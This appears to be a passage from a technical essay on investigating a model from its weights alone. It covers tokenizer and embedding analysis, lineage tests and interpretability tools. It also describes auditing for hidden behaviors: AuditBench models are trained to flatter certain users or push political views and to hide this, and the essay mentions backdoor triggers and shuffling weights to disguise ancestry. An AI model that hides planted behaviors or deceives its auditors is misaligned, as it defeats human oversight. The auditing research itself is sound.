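An investigator could estimate the pretraining mix more directly from the text the model produces. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes one method, Data Proportion Detection, which combines the proportions in a model's output with a fitted law relating data mix to performance. This avoids the problem of reused tokenizers, but post-training changes what a model writes, so an assistant's output is presumably a worse guide to the mix than a base model's.

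Developers could also make the tokenizer harder to use as evidence. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, ran a 7-billion-weight Qwen model without its merge list, splitting each word by repeatedly taking the longest token that fits. The model performed about as well as before, so a company could release a model without publishing the merge list. It would also have to renumber the tokens, because token numbers usually follow the order in which the tokens were created, and Hayase and colleagues show that the merges can be worked out from that order.

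An operator who suspects a particular dataset can ask a narrower question, which is whether the tokenizer's sample included it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced tests for this and found that the tokenizers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 contain distinctive tokens that such tests could use. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain which tokens matter. In their simplified model, a string becomes a token if it is frequent enough:

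count in the rest of the text + count in the suspected dataset ≥ threshold

A common word enters the vocabulary with or without the dataset, so its presence is no evidence that the dataset was used. A string that is rare elsewhere but frequent in the dataset is probably there because of the dataset. To estimate how many such tokens would turn up by chance, the tester trains "shadow" tokenizers on known collections of text. Jain and colleagues needed 8 to 20 of them, where the best earlier method used 96. The shadow tokenizers must be trained with the developer's procedure and on similar text, and an operator with only the weights would have to guess both. A positive result would still be evidence only about the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's pretraining data.

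### Tokens the model hardly saw

When the tokenizer's text differs from the model's, some tokens end up in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find them from the embeddings. At each training step, only the tokens in the current batch get a gradient on their input embeddings. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, and for an absent token the shrinking is all that happens:

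embedding(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) · embedding(t)

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the embedding of a token that never appeared in the training data has a small norm (the length of the vector). If the developer did not apply weight decay to the embeddings, that token's embedding stays at its starting value, which is usually small too.

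This works only if the model keeps its input embeddings separate from the output matrix, which scores how likely each token is to come next. Some models use a single matrix for both, so every row changes at every training step as the model learns to give low scores to all the tokens that did not come next. The rows of unseen tokens drift in a shared direction, so Land and Bartolo look for rows that point the same way as those of tokens known to be unused, such as tokens for bytes that never appear in valid text.

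They checked their measures on OLMo, whose training data are public, and found that the measures tracked how often each token appeared in the training data, over ten orders of magnitude. They also prompted the model to repeat each of about 50,000 tokens. It gave 191 of them a probability below 1%, and 175 of those were among the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings.

Counting under-trained tokens also gives an operator a rough check on the tokenizer-based estimate, because a model with many of them was probably trained on different text than its tokenizer. GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo use the same tokenizer, which was trained on a public dataset called the Pile. GPT-NeoX-20B was also trained on the Pile, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens among its 993 most suspicious candidates. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which was trained on other data.

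Under-trained tokens also cause one of the few faults that an operator can trace to training from the weights alone. When asked to repeat such a token, a model may produce something unrelated or refuse to spell it. This happens because the string was common enough in the tokenizer's training text to become a token but nearly absent from the model's. An operator can find these tokens without any records and block them in the input.

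### What gpt-oss's embeddings suggest about its data

An outside analysis published in September 2025 applied this idea to gpt-oss. Of the roughly 200,000 tokens, about 936 had very low norms, clustered around 2, while the largest norms were above 200. The low-norm tokens were reserved special tokens, some raw bytes and one odd byte sequence. The analysis concluded that the model had never been trained on them.

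A reader objected that the norm mixes many influences, and that the argument depends on two unestablished facts about training, that the embeddings were subject to weight decay and that they were separate from the output matrix. An operator can check the second by looking at whether the file contains one matrix or two, but would need the developer's records for the decay setting. The objection does not matter much for the low-norm group, which includes the bytes that valid text never contains, as expected of a group of unseen tokens whether their embeddings shrank or started small. It is more serious for another suggestion in the analysis, that the average norm of the unseen tokens could be used to work out how many steps the training took, because this would also require the decay strength, the learning rate and the starting norm.

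The highest norms are much harder to interpret. Among English tokens, they belonged to words such as "accordingly", "code", "logic" and "Let's", which is consistent with extensive late training on reasoning and programming, though some of these words are common anyway. Among tokens in other scripts, they included words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and Chinese phrases that advertise lotteries and pornography. If the model had rarely seen these phrases, their norms should have been low, and the analysis did not explain why they were high.

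A model receives each token as a number, without the characters inside it, so it can translate a one-token phrase only if it learned the token's meaning in training. The analysis prompted two gpt-oss models and three sizes of GPT-5, which shares their tokenizer, to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name the language of each, with four tries per token. Both gpt-oss models were right every time about a phrase that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free". None of the five models ever recognized one of the lottery phrases. Claude 4, used as a control, translated them all, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

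This is fairly good evidence that the explicit phrase was somewhere in OpenAI's training data, but it does not show that OpenAI trained on pornographic websites. The phrases that the models recognized tended to have more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.45), where some of them occur in spam and others in lists of strings for moderators to block. The model may have learned the phrase from one of these blocklists. The correlation is only weak evidence that the models learned the phrases from GitHub, since a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere. An investigator would need the training data to tell these explanations apart and determine whether OpenAI's filters had failed.

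The embeddings helped here mainly by suggesting which tokens to ask about. Most training text contains no string this unusual, and for ordinary text the embeddings don't indicate one source over another.

### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

The weights give much firmer evidence about ancestry than about data. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Two models trained on the same data from different random starts therefore count as independent, and a model trained from scratch to imitate another's outputs counts as independent of that model.

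The test relies on a symmetry. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and shuffling them, together with the weights that lead in and out, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Which unit ends up in which position depends only on the random starting weights, so if model A is independent of model B, its units should match B's no better in their actual order than in a shuffled one. The tester makes T shuffled copies of A and computes

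p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues get much smaller ones with a faster version. For each layer, they pair every unit in A with its closest counterpart in B and measure how strongly the paired units' positions correlate. Unit 500 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 500 of its parent, but its closest match in an independent model could be at any position. They then combine the p-values from all the layers into one using a standard formula, Fisher's method.

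The test correctly classified all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, including 69 related pairs. It identified Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. It produced no false positives on two OLMo-style models that the team trained on the same data from different random initializations, although the team tracked them for only 18 billion tokens.

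The most relevant case for an operator who has only the weights is Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Comparing it with Meta's Llama 2 70B gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. Comparing Llama 2 with two other models of the same size gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Someone with the Miqu file and no documentation could have learned from the weights that it was related to Llama 2, and would then have had a public model to compare it with.

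Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test. Each unit in these layers has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both sets together or the model stops working. The test pairs up the units of A and B twice, once from each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Its output is not an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models. The test also works on models with different architectures, and can identify which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

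Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, deal with shuffling in another way. They multiply the matrix that leads out of a layer's hidden units by the matrix that leads in. The order of the units cancels out of the product M, so shuffling cannot affect it. Independently trained models turn out to have products with something in common, a component proportional to the identity matrix I, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

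R = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. The remainder, called the centered residual signature, is specific to a model and its relatives. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching layers. Compared with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995, and Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. None of seven independent models with the same architecture scored above 0.0004.

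Calculating the score doesn't require any text or running either model, but both models must have the same depth and width. Someone can also lower the score on purpose. In a test on a very small network, an attacker reduced a descendant's score to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5% drop in performance. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of independence when someone had a reason to disguise the model's ancestry.

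### Relationships that the weights do not show

A model can learn to behave like another without inheriting any of its weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, small models trained from scratch to imitate a teacher scored about 0.002 on a weight test, the same as unrelated models. Developers often use other companies' models to write their training data, as the K2 Team did, and a fault could pass from one model to another this way without a weight test detecting the connection.

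Comparing outputs can reveal some of these relationships. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 open models and measured how much their lists of the 20 likeliest next tokens overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.22 for pairs with no known relationship, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their base models, and 0.48 for models trained on the same data but sharing no weights. If two models have unrelated weights but unusually similar outputs, it is reasonable to suspect shared data or imitation. However, each of the two related groups had only three pairs.

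Outputs identify a model's base less precisely. For five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from public base models, the true base ranked first among 33 candidates once and second four times, usually behind a close relative.

Output tests are also the only option when the possible relative is available only through a company's interface. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether two models choose the same next token more often than unrelated control models do. On more than 600 small models, the test found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were real. Models trained on similar data could still cause false alarms.

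### Reconstructing a family tree

Many public models are fine-tuned versions of other fine-tuned versions, and an investigator may want to know where in the chain a fault entered. None of the tests above show which of two related models came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover the direction from the probabilities that the models assign to text. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later descendants inherit some of the increase. For each task, the team measures how much better model m predicts the examples than model f does, and then calculates

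score(f → m) = largest gain − max(second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

The score is high when m has gained on exactly one task relative to f and stayed level on the rest, as expected if f is m's direct parent. If f were m's grandparent, m would have gained on two tasks, and if f were m's child, m would show a loss. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

The team tested this on 25 small trees, most with seven models. The method identified the right parent for 74% of the models when it used the actual fine-tuning examples, and for 56% when it used other examples of the same tasks. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The tests assumed that the investigator knew the original model and every task used in fine-tuning, and that no member of the family was missing.

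An operator who has the weights of every model in the family can do better. Ogawa and colleagues mention in a footnote that linking the models by the distance between their weights recovered every connection in every tree, though not its direction. An operator who knows which model is the original base can work out the directions, because every link must lead away from it. Otherwise, an earlier method called MoTHer infers them from the shape of the weight distribution. Release dates would often reveal them too. Reconstructing the tree is therefore fairly tractable for public models. Outside an experiment, it is harder to ensure that no intermediate model is missing, since a company may have fine-tuned a model several times and released only the last version.

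### What an ancestor gives an investigator

If the operator knows the suspect model's ancestor, they can compare the two. Subtracting the ancestor's weights from the suspect model's leaves only what changed, and running both models on the same text shows whether the fault is new. If the ancestor has the fault too, the operator can rule out the later fine-tuning as its origin. If the ancestor is a popular public model, the operator can also use tools that other people have built for it, such as sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features and often still work on a fine-tuned descendant. The ancestor's known weaknesses may also carry over. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts developed on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models.

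In the best case, the ancestor is a fully open model such as OLMo. The operator then has the ancestor's pretraining data, logs and checkpoints, and lacks records only of what happened afterward. A Llama or Qwen ancestor would be less useful, since their makers have released the weights without the training data.

A proprietary frontier model may have no public relative. Its developer probably trained it from random weights and kept the base model private, in which case every comparison with a public model will correctly show that the two are independent. Llama 3's tokenizer contains all of GPT-3.5's merges, but this is not evidence that the models share weights. Without a relative, the operator has to compare the model with a substitute and build their own interpretability tools.

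## Building interpretability tools for a model from scratch

Interpretability tools turn a model's activations into something a person can read or adjust. To build their own tools, an operator who cannot reuse those made for a public ancestor needs the weights, computing power and some text. None of the tools below requires the developer's text, but the choice of text matters a lot for some of them.

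### Reading the residual stream

While a model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The list starts out as the token's embedding. Each layer then computes something from it and adds the result:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the list as it enters layer ℓ. The attention block's output, a(ℓ), brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block's output, m(ℓ), comes from processing each token's list separately. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones. Any single block typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream, according to the same paper, so the stream is the natural place to look.

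After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by its output matrix U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same thing too early, in the middle of the model:

scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(x(ℓ))

where norm is the model's own rescaling step. If a model is about to compare a software bug to a goblin, "goblin" may top this list many layers before the end. The logit lens needs no training at all. The operator has U and only has to supply the text they are investigating, so the original training data would not improve it.

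The middle layers may not represent things in the form that U expects, however, and then the logit lens gives nonsense. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a technique, now known as the J-lens, that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a set of experiments on open models run mostly by an AI agent, explains the calculation. It nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ, records how the final layer's list moves, and averages the response over many prompts:

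J(ℓ) = average of ∂x(final) / ∂x(ℓ)

scores at layer ℓ = U · J(ℓ) · x(ℓ)

If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens, apart from the rescaling. The J-lens needs a sample of prompts to average over, but these can be public and don't need labels.

### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the residual stream. To build one for sycophancy, an operator could collect a few hundred flattering replies and a few hundred plain ones, run the model on all of them, save the activations at one layer, and fit

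p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the reply is flattering, w has one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. For a model whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, the probe has 8,193 numbers to fit, which takes seconds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* calls this "the dumbest possible technique", and it often works anyway.

A probe can pick up the wrong thing. If the flattering replies are also longer, it may learn to measure length. An accurate probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. Steering tests this more directly. The operator subtracts the average activations for the plain replies from the average for the flattering ones to get a vector v, and then adds a multiple of it while the model is writing:

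x(ℓ) ← x(ℓ) + αv

If a positive α makes the model flatter people and a negative α stops it, this direction can cause the behavior. The model may still produce flattery through a different mechanism when it isn't being steered. A large α also tends to make it write gibberish.

Both tools require labeled examples of the behavior, so the operator has to know what is wrong before building them. The pretraining data would hardly help, but the developer's logs would, because real cases of a fault make better examples than invented ones. An operator who knows how to trigger the fault can also generate real cases by running the model.

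### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not require the operator to name a concept in advance. It rests on the hypothesis that the activations for a token are a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large number of possible ones. The autoencoder tries to find these directions by learning to take activations apart and put them back together. Lieberum and colleagues train theirs with

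f = JumpReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

where

- x is the model's activations for one token, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them.
- f lists how active each feature is. It has many more entries than x, but nearly all of them are zero.
- JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the autoencoder learns separately for each feature.
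- each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction.
- λ sets the price of an active feature. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Without the last term, the autoencoder could reconstruct x almost perfectly from a dense mixture of features that no one can interpret. The term is hard to train with because slightly changing a threshold usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, which gives no gradient. Lieberum and colleagues therefore use an approximate gradient. Other designs penalize the sum of the feature activations or keep only the K largest. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues instead penalize the distance from a target number of active features, which is between 10 and 150 per token in the autoencoders they released.

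The result is a list of thousands or millions of numbered features without names. To label a feature, a program typically collects the passages that activate it most and asks a language model what they have in common. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows a feature labeled as relating to online scams and fraudulent emails, which is active on "discounted", "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam". Operators can also use features to steer the model. In the same announcement, a model that normally says it has no personal preferences answers that its favorite activity is plundering for treasure when a set of pirate features is turned up.

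Labels can be wrong, and it is also hard to judge a whole autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues say researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of quality. One common test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Autoencoders trained on the residual stream do worse on this test than those trained on single blocks, probably because every later layer receives the error.

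An autoencoder learns only from activations that occur in the text the operator runs, so the choice of text matters more for this tool than for the others. Even Google, which trained the Gemma models, did not always use a model's own training data. For the base versions of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues used the kind of text on which Google had pretrained Gemma 1. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public datasets, had the models answer them, and fine-tuned the base models' autoencoders on the results. Anyone with the weights could repeat that last step. The interpretability company Goodfire built an autoencoder for Llama-3-8B without access to Meta's records. Its *understanding and steering llama 3* reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the same two public datasets, gave the most effective features for chat.

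The original pretraining data would therefore probably improve an autoencoder only a little for ordinary concepts. It could help much more with a hidden behavior. If a backdoor responds to a trigger that never appears in the operator's text, the autoencoder has no examples from which to learn a feature for it. A developer could run the model on the actual post-training data, which would contain the trigger.

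### What an autoencoder costs

Take a model whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, and store each number in two bytes. A billion tokens of text then produce

1,000,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 terabytes

of activations for a single layer. The text itself takes about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per token. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of autoencoders for a model half as wide, avoids storing the activations. Its training program runs the language model until a buffer is full, trains the autoencoder on the buffer in random order, and refills it when half is gone. This saves disk space, but the operator has to run the language model again for every autoencoder they train later. Lieberum and colleagues found it at least ten times cheaper to store activations for 10 to 100 days than to generate them a second time.

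Building these tools takes a moderate amount of computing. Suppose the model has 70 billion weights and the operator trains an autoencoder with 131,072 features on its middle layer. A model does about two operations per weight for each token it processes, so running half of it on a billion tokens takes 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The autoencoder has about 2.1 billion weights, and training it takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ in total. An Nvidia H100 chip doing 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum, would need about 58 hours for both, compared with 2.1 million hours for training the larger gpt-oss model.

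Published suites take far more computing power because they use more text and cover every layer. Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for autoencoders of this size. By the same arithmetic, training one on that much text for each layer of an 80-layer model would take about 6,500 chip-hours if the operator collected all the layers' activations in one pass. *Gemma Scope* covered three places in each layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, plus a few layers of the 27-billion-weight one, at several levels of sparsity. It includes more than 2,000 autoencoders. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For the successor to *Gemma Scope*, which covers five models with up to 27 billion weights, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion autoencoder weights.

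An operator investigating a single fault doesn't need a full suite. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained autoencoders for only one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model, using about 50 million tokens, after standardizing the activations with about 500 million. Autoencoders trained on so little data will presumably miss rare concepts.

These methods also work on models much larger than Gemma. In 2024 Anthropic scaled autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. Outsiders have since trained them on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Kimi K3 seems to be the largest open model for which outsiders have reported similar interpretability results, though that work studied the model's own neurons without an autoencoder. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Kimi. At four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so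 an operator needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load the model. For a stolen or inherited frontier model, getting enough hardware to run it may be harder than training the autoencoder.

### Tools that describe activations in words

An investigator using an autoencoder still has to search through many features. The investigator can instead ask an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models for general use, following earlier work on narrower versions.

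The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter. The investigator runs the original model on a text and saves the activations from a layer. They then write the oracle a prompt containing a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and insert one saved activation vector at each placeholder. The oracle generates an answer in ordinary language.

According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training data have three components. The first is LatentQA, a dataset of conversations about activations. The second is a set of classification tasks that ask yes-or-no questions about the text that produced the activations. The third uses FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, to train the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations it receives. This task needs no labels, so an operator can produce as many examples as their budget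 allows. None of these components comes from the developer of the model under study. That model's original training data would probably add little, since the paper's improvements come from other changes, such as drawing activations from several layers and training on text that the model itself wrote.

A fluent answer from an oracle is hard to check. The activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, which would add nothing to what the investigator could already see. *Activation Oracles* addresses this with tests in which the answer is in the activations but not in the text. Some of these tests use fine-tuned models, whose activations the oracles were not trained on.

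Oracles also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An operator who gets the answer "no" should therefore check it with a probe, if they can label enough examples to train one. If the oracle is a copy of a suspect model that learned in post-training to avoid a subject, the oracle might avoid it too.

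### Are the neurons already readable?

Autoencoders became popular because interpreting individual neurons had seemed hopeless. Neurons are the hidden units in an MLP block. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, and the block adds that number times a fixed vector back to the stream. An investigator could interpret the model neuron by neuron if each one stood for a single concept, but many respond to several things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) gave this as the reason for looking for better units. Its best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

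In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was misread. Most neurons in current language models can take both positive and negative values, so Cammarata counts each neuron's two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it a random mixture. Cammarata found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

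The figure of 90% is an estimate, and it depends on what counts as one job and how far down the list of weak activations the auditor goes. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

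In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what activates neurons and used the J-lens to see what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

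If neurons can replace autoencoder features, the operator can skip training autoencoders and avoid their reconstruction errors, because neurons are parts of the model itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used them to trace which parts of a model produce an output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. The operator would still have to pay for AI agents to examine and describe the neurons that matter, and Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million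 poles.

Even if each neuron is readable, the whole computation may not be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could not realistically read 286,000 neuron descriptions to explain one token. Some of those neurons presumably matter much more than others for a particular fault, so tracing methods like the one Arora and colleagues built are important.

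The connections between readable parts can also mislead. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat neurons as mixtures, but they describe a problem that would remain even with perfect units. All the parts of a model write to and read from the same residual stream, so two parts can have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together on real text. An operator who read only the weights could mistake such a connection for part of a mechanism, and would have to run text through the model to find out which connections it uses. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which would make both sides partly right.

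The most relevant objection for an investigator of misbehavior is about the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* what documents Goodfire tested, and suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and under-trained tokens. A neuron could have one clear function on ordinary web pages but do something else in the unusual contexts where a model misbehaves. Autoencoder features have the same problem, because their labels come from whatever text the operator used.

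### Why a feature does not identify the training event

Suppose an operator had the weights of the goblin-prone GPT-5.4 and found a goblin feature that is active just before the model mentions goblins. If turning the feature down stopped the mentions, the operator would have located the habit and might have a way to suppress it. But the model would almost certainly have had a goblin feature anyway, because goblins appear often in pretraining text. The reward for a nerdy personality presumably made the model use this existing concept more often, and the feature looks much the same whichever stage of training encouraged it.

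Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models that had planted faults, including backdoors and emergent misalignment, with those of their base versions. They found that fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. A neuron involved in a fault may therefore have had its function long before the fault was introduced.

Better tools would not show which training history produced a model's final weights, because many different histories could have led to the same weights, and probes, autoencoders and oracles all work from activations computed with those weights.

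Feature labels can mislead readers about what a model was trained on, because the passages displayed next to a feature come from the operator's text. A feature may be most active on posts from a fantasy gaming forum only because the operator's sample included that forum, and the developer may never have trained on it.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. Someone with only the weights can investigate both by rerunning the model on the same input, if they have it. The results can also suggest which part of training to examine. If features related to grading and test scores are active whenever a model flatters its users, reinforcement learning becomes a more plausible cause. But the model could also have learned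 about graders from web pages, and distinguishing these explanations would require training records, or at least an earlier version of the model.

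## Finding hidden behavior by questioning the model

Interpretability tools show how a model processes the text it is given, so an investigator first has to find text that triggers the fault. A developer can take real examples from user complaints and logs, but an operator without those records has to guess what might be wrong, write inputs that would reveal it, and revise the guess after reading the outputs.

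### Ways of questioning a model

If post-training teaches a model to conceal something, the model may conceal it only when writing the assistant's replies. An operator can test this because they control every token the model reads, including the markers that separate instructions, users' messages and replies.

The simplest method is to vary the prompt. A model that flatters only doctors will look normal to everyone else, so an investigator can change the subject, the system prompt, the length of the conversation or who the user claims to be. Another method is prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the reply and lets the model continue. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for its secret and starting its answer with "My secret is:".

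In text completion, the investigator leaves out the chat markers and supplies plain text, such as the opening of a news article about the model. The model then continues the text as a base model would. To sample the user's turn, the investigator ends the input with the marker that opens a user's message, and the model writes what a user might say. Commercial interfaces don't usually offer this, but anyone who runs the weights can do it.

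Reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so researchers have built investigator agents. These are language models that question the model under study, keep notes, follow up on odd answers and then list its suspected hidden behaviors.

### How AuditBench works

To find out which methods work, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

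The team planted each behavior in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behavior and half ordinary. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. Models trained on the documents learned about the behavior from descriptions and then showed it themselves.

Many of the models admitted their behavior when asked, which would have made the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts and prefills that drew out confessions, and rewrote the replies to remove the admissions. They trained half of the models with supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies and the other half with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also trains the model away from the original confessions. They report that before this training, models trained on demonstrations confessed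 on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%. The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set system prompts, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviors, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran this 16 times for each target and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

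Allowing ten guesses is generous, but an operator could test ten suspicions one by one. A bigger limitation is that every target had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a model that has none. An operator starting from a vague suspicion would need to know that rate.

### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behavior |
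|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made the difference by writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time, running the target on all of them and giving the investigator the results. The team calls this arrangement scaffolding. An operator can copy it easily, since it needs only a second language model and computing time.

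Sampling the user's turn was especially good at exposing the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers. The target kept generating users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the target treated people from different companies. The agent found the behavior in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on demonstrations when it could sample user turns, but rarely found it with chat alone. This is a little surprising, because the training had adjusted the weights only to predict the assistant's messages, not the users'.

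Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit overall. Autoencoders did help with one model, which argued against AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with prefilling and a helper. Against targets trained with KTO, the white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

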